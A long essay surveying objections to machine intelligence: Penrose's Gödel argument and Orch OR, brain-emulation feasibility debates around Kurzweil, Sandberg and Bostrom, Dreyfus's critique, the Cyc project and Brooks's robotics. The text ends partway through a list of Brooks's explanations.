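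In his older argument, Penrose tried to show that if our reasoning is a sound formal system, we could recognise it as sound. We would see that each axiom was true, and we would hardly rely on rules of inference we found dubious. Chalmers thought this one of the least convincing parts of the book. A simulated brain would be a huge process that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. Logicians can translate any such process into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as hard to understand as the brain itself.

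Penrose answered that engineers would at least know the learning procedures that produced a robot's mind, even if they could not follow the result. He was right, as modern neural networks show, but engineers can know how a network learned without knowing that its answers will always be true. He also doubted that natural selection could have produced an algorithm for advanced mathematics, which our remote ancestors never needed. He thought it had favoured a general ability to understand. This is plausible, but someone who thinks that ability is computable could equally accept it.

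### What follows from the theorem

Feferman agreed with Penrose that computational models of the mind were extremely implausible, but thought that Penrose's argument did nothing to support this view. He also found several technical mistakes. For example, Penrose had written that adding G(F) to a consistent system F always produces another consistent system. This fails when F is ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". F is consistent because, by Gödel's second theorem, arithmetic cannot disprove the axiom. But G(F) implies that F is consistent, and therefore that arithmetic is, which contradicts the axiom. Penrose accepted the corrections, and both men agreed that the mistakes did not in themselves damage his case.

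Feferman's more important objection was to the step from a theorem about formal systems to a conclusion about the mind. Gödel himself had been more cautious, concluding in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about equations in whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable. Penrose needs to rule out the second possibility, and Gödel's theorem does not do so. Koellner (2018) later showed that, under precise definitions of truth, proof and knowledge, Gödel's either/or can be proved, but Lucas's and Penrose's arguments for its first half fail.

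Other critics concentrated on Penrose's vocabulary. Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in 1998 that his key terms shift between loose and precise senses. Step 2 is a good illustration. It is reasonable if "know" means being justifiably confident, but the logic requires a certainty that leaves no room for error. Bringsjord (2000), in *A Refutation of Penrose's Godelian Case Against Artificial Intelligence*, also translated the argument into formal logic, and found that at best it denies the antecedent, assumes its conclusion or uses a word in two senses. (To deny the antecedent is to reason that because A implies B, not-A implies not-B.)

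### Moravec's reply

Moravec (1995) also contributed to the *Psyche* symposium with *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, a review written as a conversation in the far future between Penrose and a robot. In the story, Penrose is working on a 25,000-page rebuttal. The robots have kept him alive out of gratitude, because his failure to defend human superiority persuaded everyone else to accept intelligent machines.

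The robot points out that it can assert another robot's Gödel statement as easily as Penrose can, by using a different proof system. It offers him a sentence of his own, "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." The robot can see that this is true, but Penrose cannot believe it without making a mistake. Penrose called such sentences a travesty of his argument, which concerned the methods that mathematicians share and not his personal beliefs. He was right that the sentence is much closer to "This sentence is false" than to a statement about whole numbers. But it makes the same point as Whiteley's, that someone can be unable to assert a truth because it is about him, and not because he lacks understanding.

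Moravec also had a practical reason to doubt that intelligence requires perfect soundness. In the 1950s Herbert Gelernter wrote a program that proved theorems in geometry. Before attempting a proof, it tested the proposition by measuring a numerical diagram, and skipped the proof if the proposition failed there. Rounding errors made the diagrams slightly inconsistent, so equal lines might come out unequal, but using the diagrams still made the program far more powerful. Moravec thought human intuition worked much the same way.

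### Why Penrose looked for new physics

If people can do something that no computer can, and people are physical objects, then some physical process must be non-computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure can work out its result, however fast the computer. Penrose thought the known laws of physics allowed no such process, so he looked for a place where they were incomplete.

He found one in quantum mechanics. A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, such as being in two places. Left alone, it changes smoothly according to an equation, but when somebody measures it, they find it in just one of the states, apparently at random. Physicists still disagree about what happens at that moment. Penrose believed that the superposition really collapses and that gravity is the cause. Einstein's general relativity treats gravity as a bending of space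 and time by matter, so an object in two places involves two different shapes of space-time. Penrose expected such a combination to be unstable and to last for about

τ ≈ ħ / E

seconds, where ħ is the Planck constant divided by 2π, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E measures the gravitational difference between the two arrangements of matter. A single electron could stay in superposition almost indefinitely, while anything large enough to see would settle into one place almost at once.

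Penrose put the non-computable part of his theory in nature's choice of which state survives the collapse. He admitted that his physical reasons for this were "far from conclusive", and noted that similar theories by other physicists made the choice purely random. The case for his physics therefore rests mostly on the logical argument. Penrose disagreed, because he thought quantum theory needed a revolution whatever the truth about minds. He may be right, but a new theory of collapse could easily be computable.

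Penrose found it hard to see why running a computation should produce an inner life, but Chalmers also objected that it is no easier to see why quantum gravity should.

### Microtubules

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, suggested microtubules as the site of the quantum collapse. These are hollow tubes of protein that stiffen cells and serve as tracks for carrying material inside them. Their building block, a protein called tubulin, can switch between shapes. Hameroff and Penrose proposed that tubulins in thousands of neurons enter a shared superposition and collapse together, and that the outcome adjusts the strength of connections between neurons. They called the theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

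The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland objected that colchicine, a drug for gout, breaks up microtubules but leaves patients conscious. Penrose and Hameroff reasonably replied that little of the drug gets into the brain and that most microtubules in neurons are stable enough to resist it. Stanley Klein, another contributor to *Psyche*, raised the harder objection that a superposition would be difficult to maintain in a warm brain with floppy proteins, and would also have to spread across the gaps between neurons. Penrose called this an extraordinary challenge, but maintained that nature must somehow have met it.

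Max Tegmark, a physicist, calculated how fast the superpositions would disappear. When air molecules, water or ions bump into an object in superposition, they carry away information about its state, and the superposition soon stops having any observable effect. Physicists call this decoherence. Tegmark (2000), in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, estimated that it would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule and as little as 10⁻²⁰ seconds in a firing neuron. The brain processes that go with thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. For a microtubule, even the fastest of them is too slow by a factor of

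10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻¹³ = 10¹⁰, or ten billion.

Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski objected in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* (Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski, 2002) that Tegmark had modelled a different kind of superposition from theirs, with electric charges too far apart, and that his formula gave implausible results at low temperatures. Their corrected figure was 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, much longer than Tegmark's but still ten to a hundred times shorter than a millisecond. To reach the times they needed, they proposed that ordered water and a surrounding protein gel shield the microtubules. They had not measured such shielding in a living neuron.

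Not all physicists sympathetic to quantum theories of the mind accepted this defence. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, disputed parts of both calculations and concluded that Orch OR was incompatible with decoherence, although some other quantum account of the brain might work. Kurita, in *Indispensable Role of Quantum Theory in the Brain Dynamics*, agreed with Tegmark that networks of neurons cannot work as quantum computers. In a paper with the same title as Tegmark's (2000), the physicist Henry Stapp welcomed the result because his own quantum theory of mind relied on rapid decoherence.

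Hameroff and Penrose were still defending Orch OR against critics in 2014, in *Reply to seven commentaries on "Consciousness in the universe"*, and laboratories have since tested parts of the theory. In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported that a detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy had found no sign of the faint radiation that charged particles should emit if gravity causes collapse. This ruled out the simplest version of Lajos Diósi's theory, which is similar to Penrose's, but it would not rule out a version of collapse that produces no radiation.

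Two results from 2024 look better for the theory. Nathan Babcock and colleagues found that microtubules under ultraviolet light fluoresce more efficiently than their separate proteins do, and attributed this to superradiance, in which many molecules emit light collectively. But when other researchers predicted superradiance in microtubules in the 1990s, Penrose wrote that it was not, as it stood, the kind of quantum coherence his argument needed. Michael Wiest and colleagues at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats then took about 69 seconds longer to pass out under an anaesthetic. This suggests that anaesthetics may act partly on microtubules, but ordinary chemistry could also explain that action.

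Even if Orch OR is correct and rules out intelligent computers, engineers might still learn to build intelligent machines that use the same physics. Moravec's fictional Penrose makes this point when he predicts that robots will one day stumble on the quantum-gravity mechanism and acquire real mathematical intuition. The real Penrose expected that, until then, sensitive enough questioning would expose any computer's lack of understanding. That prediction looks much weaker now that AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics.

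## The objection that the brain is too little understood to copy

Penrose thought the brain did something that no computer could do. Many brain researchers accepted that the brain might well be a kind of machine, but objected that nobody knew how it worked. Kurzweil was relying on brain research to supply the software that programmers could not write.

Kurzweil distinguished two ways to use the brain. The first was the reverse engineering he had described to Lanier, in which researchers work out how each brain region processes signals and reuse those methods in machines. The second was copying a particular person's brain, connection by connection and with its memories, which he thought required much less understanding. "We need only to literally copy it," he wrote in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, but he added that doing this properly meant knowing which parts of a neuron handle information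 and which only keep it alive. The zoologist Thomas Ray quoted both remarks in *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy* and called Kurzweil ambivalent on a critical point.

Kurzweil cited rapid improvements in both scanning and modelling as evidence. In 2001 he wrote that the speed, bandwidth and cost-effectiveness of brain scanning were doubling every year. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, he had forecast that scanners would be able to capture an entire human brain by 2020 to 2025.

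Whether this follows depends on what doubles. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap based on a workshop at Oxford, reported a consensus that scans would have to distinguish blocks of tissue measuring 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A human brain of 1.4 litres contains about

1.4 × 10⁻³ m³ ÷ 1.25 × 10⁻²⁴ m³ ≈ 10²¹ such blocks.

A typical hospital scan around 2000 divided the brain into about a million cubes, each a millimetre across. If the number of cubes doubled every year, scanners would need about fifty years to reach the detail needed to copy a brain. If resolution doubled every year in all three directions, they would need about seventeen, which fits Kurzweil's date. Electron microscopes could already see enough detail, but only in thin slices of dead tissue, so the main problem in copying a dead brain was speed.

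His best evidence for modelling was still Lloyd Watts's work on hearing. Watts's models reproduced the results of subtle experiments on human listeners, and his company later sold noise-suppression chips for mobile phones, so the method can produce useful technology. But hearing is a favourable case, because researchers know what sound enters the ear and have a good idea of what the early stages must extract from it. Nobody could describe the input and output of a region involved in planning a holiday nearly as precisely. Modelling a dozen regions out of several hundred is therefore a weaker start than it looks, because most of the rest are harder.

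### What does a neuron compute?

The neurons in most artificial neural networks are very simple. Each one multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and produces an output that depends on the total. Neuroscientists had once thought that real neurons worked in much the same way, adding up their inputs and firing a pulse when the total passed a threshold.

By 2000 this picture was changing. Koch and Segev (2000), in *The role of single neurons in information processing*, described the neuron as a much more sophisticated processor that mixes analog and digital operations. Much of the extra processing happens in the dendrites, the branches that receive the neuron's inputs. For example, an inhibitory connection partway along a branch can block a signal coming from farther out while hardly affecting signals on other branches. The neuron then computes something like "A, unless B",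 possibly in many places at once. In 2021 Segev and two colleagues needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron.

Neurons also use a great deal of chemistry. Ray pointed out that some signals go to one precise place, while hormones arrive through the blood and the gas nitric oxide spreads through the tissue. He thought this made it impossible to separate a brain's information processing from its life support. The membrane around a neuron both holds the cell together and carries the electrical signal. In 1994 Vladimir Parpura and colleagues reported that one type of glial cell, a class of cells biologists had long regarded mainly as support for neurons, could release a chemical that set off responses in neighbouring neurons.

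Kurzweil did not deny most of this. In his 2005 "Response to Critics" (also online as *Responses to contrarianism in AI*), he accepted that real neurons are more complex than the ones in neural networks, but replied that simulations of brain regions already accounted for this. He had also argued in 2001 that engineers need not model every neuron, because they could replace a large cluster with an algorithm that does the same job, often with much less computation, as Watts and the chip designer Carver Mead had done. This is a good answer only when somebody knows what job the cluster does, because otherwise engineers cannot tell which details they can leave out.

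The neuroscientist Anthony Bell made a more fundamental objection in *Levels and Loops* (1999), which Kurzweil discussed in the same 2005 chapter. Engineers design a computer so that its physics does not interfere with its logic. A programmer can ignore the exact voltage on a wire, because the circuit treats every voltage in a certain range as a 1. Bell saw no such division in the brain, where molecules affect cells, cells affect networks, and networks affect the molecules in turn. If he was right, there may be no level below which a modeller can safely ignore the details.

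Sandberg and Bostrom treated it as an open question whether the brain can be simulated at some level of detail without tracking everything below that level. They called this property scale separation, and agreed that emulation would be infeasible without it. Physicists can predict how a laser beam grows without following every atom, but they can't ignore the small eddies in a turbulent fluid, because these keep changing the large ones. The evidence about brains was mixed. Experimenters had found that stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's decision, so small disturbances sometimes have large effects. But brains keep working despite random molecular noise. A copy also doesn't have to do exactly what the original would have done, only what it might have done with slightly different noise, which is a much easier standard than predicting the weather.

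### The worm

The skeptics' best example was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm one millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a nearly complete diagram of the worm's wiring, which includes about 5,000 chemical connections between neurons. Fourteen years later nobody had turned the diagram into a simulation that behaved like the worm, although any personal computer could have simulated 302 simple neurons.

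The diagram left out most of what a simulation needs. It showed where the connections were, but not how strong they were or, in many cases, whether they excited or inhibited the next cell. It also didn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs, or how chemicals released elsewhere change that response. Researchers can measure some of this with electrodes, but the worm's neurons are so small that such recordings became practical only in the late 1990s.

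Kurzweil could fairly reply that few people had tried to simulate the worm, and that it was not a priority for anyone who wanted better speech recognition. Some partial models did appear, including one from 2005, described by Sandberg and Bostrom, in which simulated motor neurons moved a body made of rigid links. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to at least attempting to emulate an invertebrate, and thought computers were already fast enough for the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies. (Researchers have since mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly.) The worm example therefore leaves open whether a brain can be copied, but it does show that copying one "connection by connection" is not enough and that computing power was not what held the work back.

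### Does a short recipe make a simple brain?

Kurzweil had already cited the small size of the genome in arguing against Lanier. He extended the argument in ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online discussion with contributors to *Are We Spiritual Machines?* He said that routine compression reduces the genome's 800 million bytes to about 24 million and that only half of those describe the brain, which leaves 12 million bytes to set up 100 trillion connections.

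The compression figure is wrong if he meant it literally. The genome's repeated sequences have picked up so many small differences that even specialised programs shrink the genome by only about a fifth. But he could have reached a similar number by counting only the DNA that has a function. The parts that code for proteins make up about 1.5 percent of the genome, or 11 million bytes. If a tenth of the genome has a function, as some later estimates suggest, the total is about 75 million bytes. Even that is tiny compared with the brain's connections, so the mistake hardly affects his argument.

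The argument does show that with so few bytes, growth must reuse the same rules repeatedly, so a researcher who understands one patch of the brain's cortex should understand a good deal about the others. But the consequences of a short list of rules can still be very hard to work out. Kurzweil made this point himself in the same discussion, when somebody asked about free will. He cited Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram, who had studied simple rules whose results nobody can predict except by running a process just as long and complex.

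The worm is an even better test. Biologists published its genome in December 1998. At 97 million letters, with two bits for each letter, it takes up

97 million × 2 ÷ 8 ≈ 24 million bytes,

which happens to be Kurzweil's figure for the compressed human genome. So by the end of 1998 researchers had a complete recipe of that size, as well as a wiring diagram of the nervous system it produces, and they still could not simulate the worm.

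Engineers in 2000 could not use the genome as a recipe for growing a brain in software because they did not know how to carry it out. A gene gives the sequence of a protein's components, and the chain then folds into a shape that determines what the protein does. Nobody could reliably predict the shape from the sequence. Engineers would have to simulate this folding, or know its results, and then simulate the growth of billions of cells and years of experience. That could easily take more computing than running the finished brain.

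People can also build something without understanding it. The program that trains a modern neural network is short and its programmers understand it well, but nobody can fully explain the network it produces. A short recipe may therefore help someone who wants to build a mind by a learning process. Its length matters much less for Kurzweil's plan, which was to work out the brain's methods by examining the brain.

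### Denton and Ray

Two biologists who wrote for *Are We Spiritual Machines?* rejected the whole idea of copying the brain. One of them, Michael Denton, a biochemist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, argued that organisms and machines differ in kind. An engineer makes the parts of a machine separately and then puts them together, and a gear has the same shape whether or not it is in a clock. The parts of an organism, however, form one another. A protein's components take up their positions only as the whole chain folds, and an embryo's cells become liver or nerve through their effects on each other. Denton argued that no machine assembled, repaired or reproduced itself in this way. He concluded that the success of mechanical thinking in engineering gave little reason to expect a mechanical mind.

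Kurzweil answered that Denton had accurately described the machines of his day. He argued that engineers could use organic principles too, and were already doing so with self-organizing software, where no designer specifies the finished parts.

Denton's contrast is real, but it does not prevent simulation. Every region of air in a hurricane affects every other, but meteorologists still simulate hurricanes on computers made of separate, interchangeable parts. Mutual influence makes the calculation longer, but the computer does not have to be an organism. Proteins are among the clearest examples of parts that depend on the whole, yet in 2020 the AI program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as experiments measure them. Denton's argument is stronger against designing a brain from a list of parts than against copying one that has already grown.

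Ray, at the University of Oklahoma, had spent years evolving small self-copying programs inside computers. He asked how anyone would copy a molecule of serotonin into silicon. A metal sculpture of a brain, however exact, would not work like a brain, because metal behaves differently from brain tissue. To build a working electronic copy, engineers would have to find out what each biological part does and invent an electronic part that does the same. That requires the deep understanding that copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

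This argument is convincing against a literal silicon brain. It is less convincing against software, which can store the concentration of serotonin at each place as a number and update it by rules. Ray saw that Kurzweil might have had software in mind, but thought the passage more likely meant physical copies. Both kinds of copy require someone to know the rules that the brain's chemistry follows.

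Ray also objected that copying brains was unimaginative. He compared it with early cinema, when directors put a camera in front of a stage and filmed a play. He imagined a race of robots who have never seen carbon-based life receiving a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water, and wondering whether they could build a computer from it. They might think of molecular switches, but never of neurons, let alone a body with a stomach to feed them. People who know only organic minds, he argued, are in the same position when they look at computers. Ray expected digital intelligence, if it came at all, to be as different from ours as the digital medium is from the organic one. He proposed letting programs evolve freely on computers' unused processing time, like species in a nature reserve, and then looking for useful ones, much as people once found wheat and silk.

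He acknowledged that digital evolution had achieved little. Its creatures had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information, tens of thousands of times less than Kurzweil's compressed genome. He did not know whether the method would ever go much further.

Kurzweil had already written, in his reply to Lanier, that reverse engineering the brain was not the only route to human-level AI and that researchers would combine it with other approaches. He also expected the results to differ from people, since machines could share knowledge instantly and remember it accurately. He and Ray therefore disagreed less than Ray's title suggests, and Ray himself supposed that Kurzweil would be content with any route. The language models of the 2020s learned largely from human writing, which makes them less alien than Ray expected. They followed neither man's plan, since nobody copied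 them from a brain scan or let them evolve in the wild.

### How much detail, and how much computing?

If any of these doubts about neurons is right, copying a brain would take more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power brain models of increasing detail would need, and the year in which $1 million would buy enough hardware to run each one in real time. They gave one date based on the fast improvement of supercomputers and another based on ordinary computers.

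| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| The pulses of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

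Koch and Segev's complex neurons probably require the third row, and Ray's chemistry the fourth. In an informal poll, most people at the Oxford workshop expected the answer to lie between the second row and the fourth. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two thought that early emulations might need to track the states or locations of protein complexes. (A theory that puts the important events in microtubules, like Hameroff and Penrose's, would cost more again.)

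Sandberg and Bostrom classed Moravec's estimate of the brain with the first row and Kurzweil's with the second. Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ is still fifty times lower than their own figure for that row, because he assumed a tenth as many connections and updated each one 200 times a second instead of 1,000. (Their table also allows ten operations per update, which would make the total 10¹⁹, so the printed 10¹⁸ looks like a slip.)

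With the yearly doubling that Kurzweil assumed, a $1,000 machine that matched his own estimate in 2020 would reach

10²² operations per second after log₂(10²² ÷ 2 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 19 more years, in 2039, and

10²⁵ operations per second after about 29 more years, in 2049.

On the roadmap's trend for ordinary computers, a doubling takes about 1.9 years and the same steps take 36 and 56 years, so the chosen level of detail matters much more when progress is slow.

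A more detailed model has the advantage of requiring less insight into the brain as a whole. Researchers who model a region as a single unit must know what it computes, whereas modelling its molecules requires only physics and a complete description of the tissue, but an absurd amount of computing. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped for a level in between, where researchers understand the parts well enough to simulate them and the behaviour of the whole emerges without their having to understand it. This is the best reply to the objection that the brain is too little understood, and it depends on scale separation.

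Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and money for large scanning facilities were the most likely obstacles to large-scale simulation. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimated a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if emulation is feasible, with early successes more likely to use less detailed models. Supercomputers have since reached the second row of the table. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, but it cost about $600 million instead of $1 million. Nobody could use it to emulate a human brain, because nobody had the necessary scan or knew how to turn one into working simulated neurons. Even a supporter of emulation, writing in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, calls human-scale emulation within our lifetime "a monumental task".

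## Objections from common sense, skill and the body

For decades AI researchers hoped to build intelligent machines by writing down what people know as facts and rules, without examining the brain. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley like Searle, argued from 1965 onward that this would fail. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus became interested in AI while teaching theories of knowledge and perception at MIT, where students told him that the computer had made those theories obsolete.

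By the third edition of his main book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) thought events had settled the matter. He conceded that nobody had proved rule-based AI impossible, but called it a dead end. He quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT, who predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1982 Minsky called it one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

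### Skill without rules

Dreyfus thought that common sense consists mostly of skills, and that skills do not consist of rules. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, had used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people show in skilled action but cannot fully put into words. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to tip to one side steers toward that side, and the resulting curve keeps the bicycle up. At speed v and angle of lean θ, the curve must have a radius of

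r = v² ÷ (g × tan θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a lean of five degrees, that is about 10 metres at 3 metres per second and 42 metres at twice the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it doesn't help anyone stay upright.

Defenders of rule-based AI answered that people follow such rules unconsciously. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that since we learned to tie our shoelaces by following a rule, we must still be following it. Dreyfus replied that by this reasoning, anyone who learned to cycle with training wheels must still be using invisible ones.

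His brother Stuart, who worked with computers, had described how people rely less on rules as they gain skill. A beginner at chess counts pieces and follows simple advice about controlling the centre. A more experienced player notices features of the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side. A grandmaster usually sees a good move at once and then checks it. Critics pointed out that this describes how expertise feels, and the brain might be applying rules unconsciously. But on Kurzweil's figure of 200 calculations per second at each connection, a player who recognises a position in half a second has time for only about 100 steps in a row. That is too few to search a long list of rules one by one, though the brain could apply many rules at once.

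The bicycle example also shows a limit of the argument from tacit knowledge. Physicists have the formula, and an engineer can use it to program a machine to balance. Someone else may be able to write down a skill that its owner can't explain. Dreyfus needed the stronger claim that nobody could write down everyday understanding, and he based it mainly on the problem of relevance.

### Which facts matter?

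In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem. Suppose that a robot carries a cup of tea from the kitchen to the living room. Its program must record that the cup has moved, and that the tea and the spoon have moved with it. It must also record that the sugar bowl is still in the kitchen and that the walls are the same colour as before. If the robot can perform 100 actions and keeps track of 1,000 facts, a programmer who covers every case separately has to write

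100 × 1,000 = 100,000 statements,

nearly all of which say that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

Logicians later found good ways to avoid this, by letting a program assume that everything stays the same unless a rule changes it. But somebody still has to write the rules for what changes. The tea may spill if the robot hurries, the spill may stain the carpet, and the guest may have asked for coffee. Philosophers therefore use "frame problem" for the broader question of how anyone can tell which facts matter in a situation without checking all of them.

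Dreyfus's example was walking into a familiar kind of room. People ignore the dust unless they are there to clean it, and ignore the windows unless the room is hot. They don't seem to run through a list of facts about rooms and reject most of them. A program with such a list would have to identify its situation before it could select the relevant facts, but it would need those facts to identify the situation.

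Dreyfus illustrated this circle with a baseball manager who has a computer full of statistics. The manager replaces one batter with another who has a lower average, because the new batter does better in day games. The owner objects that the new batter does worse against left-handed pitchers. Each new statistic gives them something else to argue about, and Dreyfus thought that only experience could tell the manager which ones counted. Baseball is a poor example, because a statistician can weigh all these factors together, and teams soon began hiring people to do so. This works because every game produces the same kinds of record. His argument is much stronger for everyday life, which has no fixed list of things to measure.

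It also led to the prediction that a program that has to search its facts for the relevant ones would become slower as it acquired more of them. People who know more about a subject usually find what they need faster.

### The body and a way of life

Dreyfus thought that people's sense of relevance comes from having a body and growing up in a culture. He borrowed an example from an opponent, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers know that "it" means the dog. If the second sentence says instead that she pressed her nose up against it, they know that "it" means the window. Dreyfus thought they do this by imagining themselves on the pavement outside the shop rather than by consulting facts about dogs and glass.

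His example from culture was the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu's account of societies where exchanging gifts is important. Someone who immediately returns an identical object has refused the gift, so the return must come later and be different. Nobody has a rule for how much later or how different, but members of the culture get it right. Some can even invent a kind of gift that no list of existing customs would include, and everybody recognises it as suitable.

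In a television debate, Dreyfus's opponents cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had a body with feelings, could move around in the world, and was an expert at conversation. In *Embedded or embodied*, the sociologist Collins (1996) accepted Dreyfus's predictions but found faults in his theory. Collins has argued that Madeleine learned mainly by taking part in a community's talk, and that this matters more than the body. Because Madeleine had a body, her case shows only that a person can do without a great deal of bodily skill, not that a mind needs no body at all.

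### Cyc

Lenat agreed that computers lacked common sense but thought people should type it in. He started the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, complained that large programs were brittle when given problems their builders had not foreseen. A medical program, for instance, might diagnose a rusty car with measles. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, described the original ten-year plan to encode 400 articles from a desk encyclopedia, together with everything a reader needs to know already to understand them.

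In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) explained why a computer couldn't learn common sense just by reading. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. A program must already know something about police and demonstrators to read such sentences correctly, so it can't learn that knowledge from them. Lenat's solution was to enter about a million facts by hand, after which the program could begin to learn from text.

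A typical entry in Cyc states that if you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, each half is a lump of peanut butter too, whereas half a table is not a table. Cyc treats such statements as true unless something overrides them, and each belongs to one or more contexts, so vampires can exist in fiction but nowhere else. One general rule that different professions rarely overlap, applied to a thousand professions, replaces about half a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

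By 1995 Lenat's team had entered roughly a million statements using 100,000 concepts. In *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a *Los Angeles Times* report, Hiltzik (2001) put the total at 1.4 million after 500 person-years of work and $50 million. The staff of 65 included about 20 philosophers.

In a 1998 Pentagon test, teams had to load 300 pages of difficult material into their systems and then answer strategic questions. According to Lenat's company, Cyc scored better than the dozen other systems put together. But the test showed that Cyc could reason well about material people had just given it, which is different from having common sense.

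In 1994 Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, prepared a list of questions to test Cyc's common sense, but most were far too hard for it. Finney told the Extropians list in 2001 that Cyc had contained the fact that bread is food, but nothing to show that bread is not a drink. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes, and it recorded that the Earth has an atmosphere but not that the sky is blue. Finney doubted that tripling the number of statements in Cyc since 1994 had made much difference.

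More data entry could fill these gaps, but Pratt also ran into the problem that Dreyfus had predicted. When he asked whether people can run, the system seemed to get stuck searching its own database. Pratt told Hiltzik that the system had no mechanism for finding specific facts. The programmers later said they had fixed this, but as far as Finney could discover, they did not invite Pratt back to check.

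Hand entry was also far too slow. The figures for 2001 give

1.4 million statements ÷ 500 person-years = 2,800 per person-year,

or about a dozen per working day, at $36 each. In Kurzweil Library's *Firm aims to ‘computerize’ common sense* (2002), Lenat forecast that Cyc would hold 100 million pieces of knowledge within five years, about as many as a typical person has. His staff of 65 would have needed more than 500 years to enter them at the old rate, so he must have expected most of them to come from the public or from automatic learning. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, put the eventual total at about 30 million, after 2,000 person-years, and concluded that the project had failed. Davis reported that most AI researchers shared that opinion, though he noted that paying customers had supported Cyc for thirty years.

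Douglas Hofstadter objected to Cyc's aim itself. He told Hiltzik that intelligence meant choosing among partly good options with imperfect knowledge, and did not rest on a vast stock of facts. Cyc's record supports his and Dreyfus's objections to writing common sense down, but it does not settle whether a machine could acquire the same knowledge in some other way.

### What Dreyfus thought of neural networks

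Dreyfus treated neural networks differently from rule-based programs. He had long lacked an answer to people who asked what the mind could be doing if it was not following rules. He and his brother had suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, but nobody had found any. Neural networks gave him a much better answer, because they learn from examples without being given rules. One network, NETtalk, learned to read English text aloud. Researchers who examined several trained versions found no consistent set of features that they used, so the skill did not seem to require a theory of pronunciation.

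Dreyfus doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do. He retold a story in which the US army trained a network to tell whether a photograph of a forest contained tanks. The network worked perfectly on the original photographs but failed on new ones. The army had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty forest on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus gave no source, and the story may be a legend, but networks do make mistakes of this kind. He thought that a network would draw the distinctions people draw only if it shared their sense of what matters. Researchers could build in some restrictions for a particular task, but he argued that much of the intelligence would then be theirs.

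Dreyfus was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards it receives. A backgammon program had reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, without being taught any correct moves. Dreyfus called the method a small step in the right direction. But the rules of backgammon determine who has won, while somebody would have to invent a way to score how well a person lives among other people. He saw no prospect of substantial progress in the foreseeable future, and wrote that neural network research was probably "merely getting its deserved chance to fail".

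### Brooks's insects and the missing idea

Rodney Brooks had responded to the failures of rule-based AI by connecting robots' sensors to their motors much more directly. Earlier robots built an internal model of their surroundings, planned their actions and then carried them out. Counterbalance's *Embodied Robotics and Emergent Behaviors* describes his six-legged robot Genghis, which combined simple behaviours such as standing up, walking over obstacles and chasing. It had no central planner, but people who watched it saw something like a hunting insect. NASA's Sojourner rover used the same approach to drive itself on Mars in 1997.

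Dreyfus admired similar work by other researchers at MIT, but noticed that the programmers had decided in advance what their systems should respond to. This was true of Genghis as well, so the robot did not have to discover what was worth chasing.

Brooks was not satisfied either. Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, an article for *Nature*, observed that computer models of fluids and planets were accurate while models of living things never worked as well as the real thing. He considered four explanations:

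- **Researchers had a few settings wrong.** Neural networks might work better with five layers than with the usual three, for example. He thought this unlikely, since somebody would probably have stumbled on the right settings by then.
- **The models were too simple.** Researchers might have all the right components and need only to put more of them together. He thought this unlikely too.
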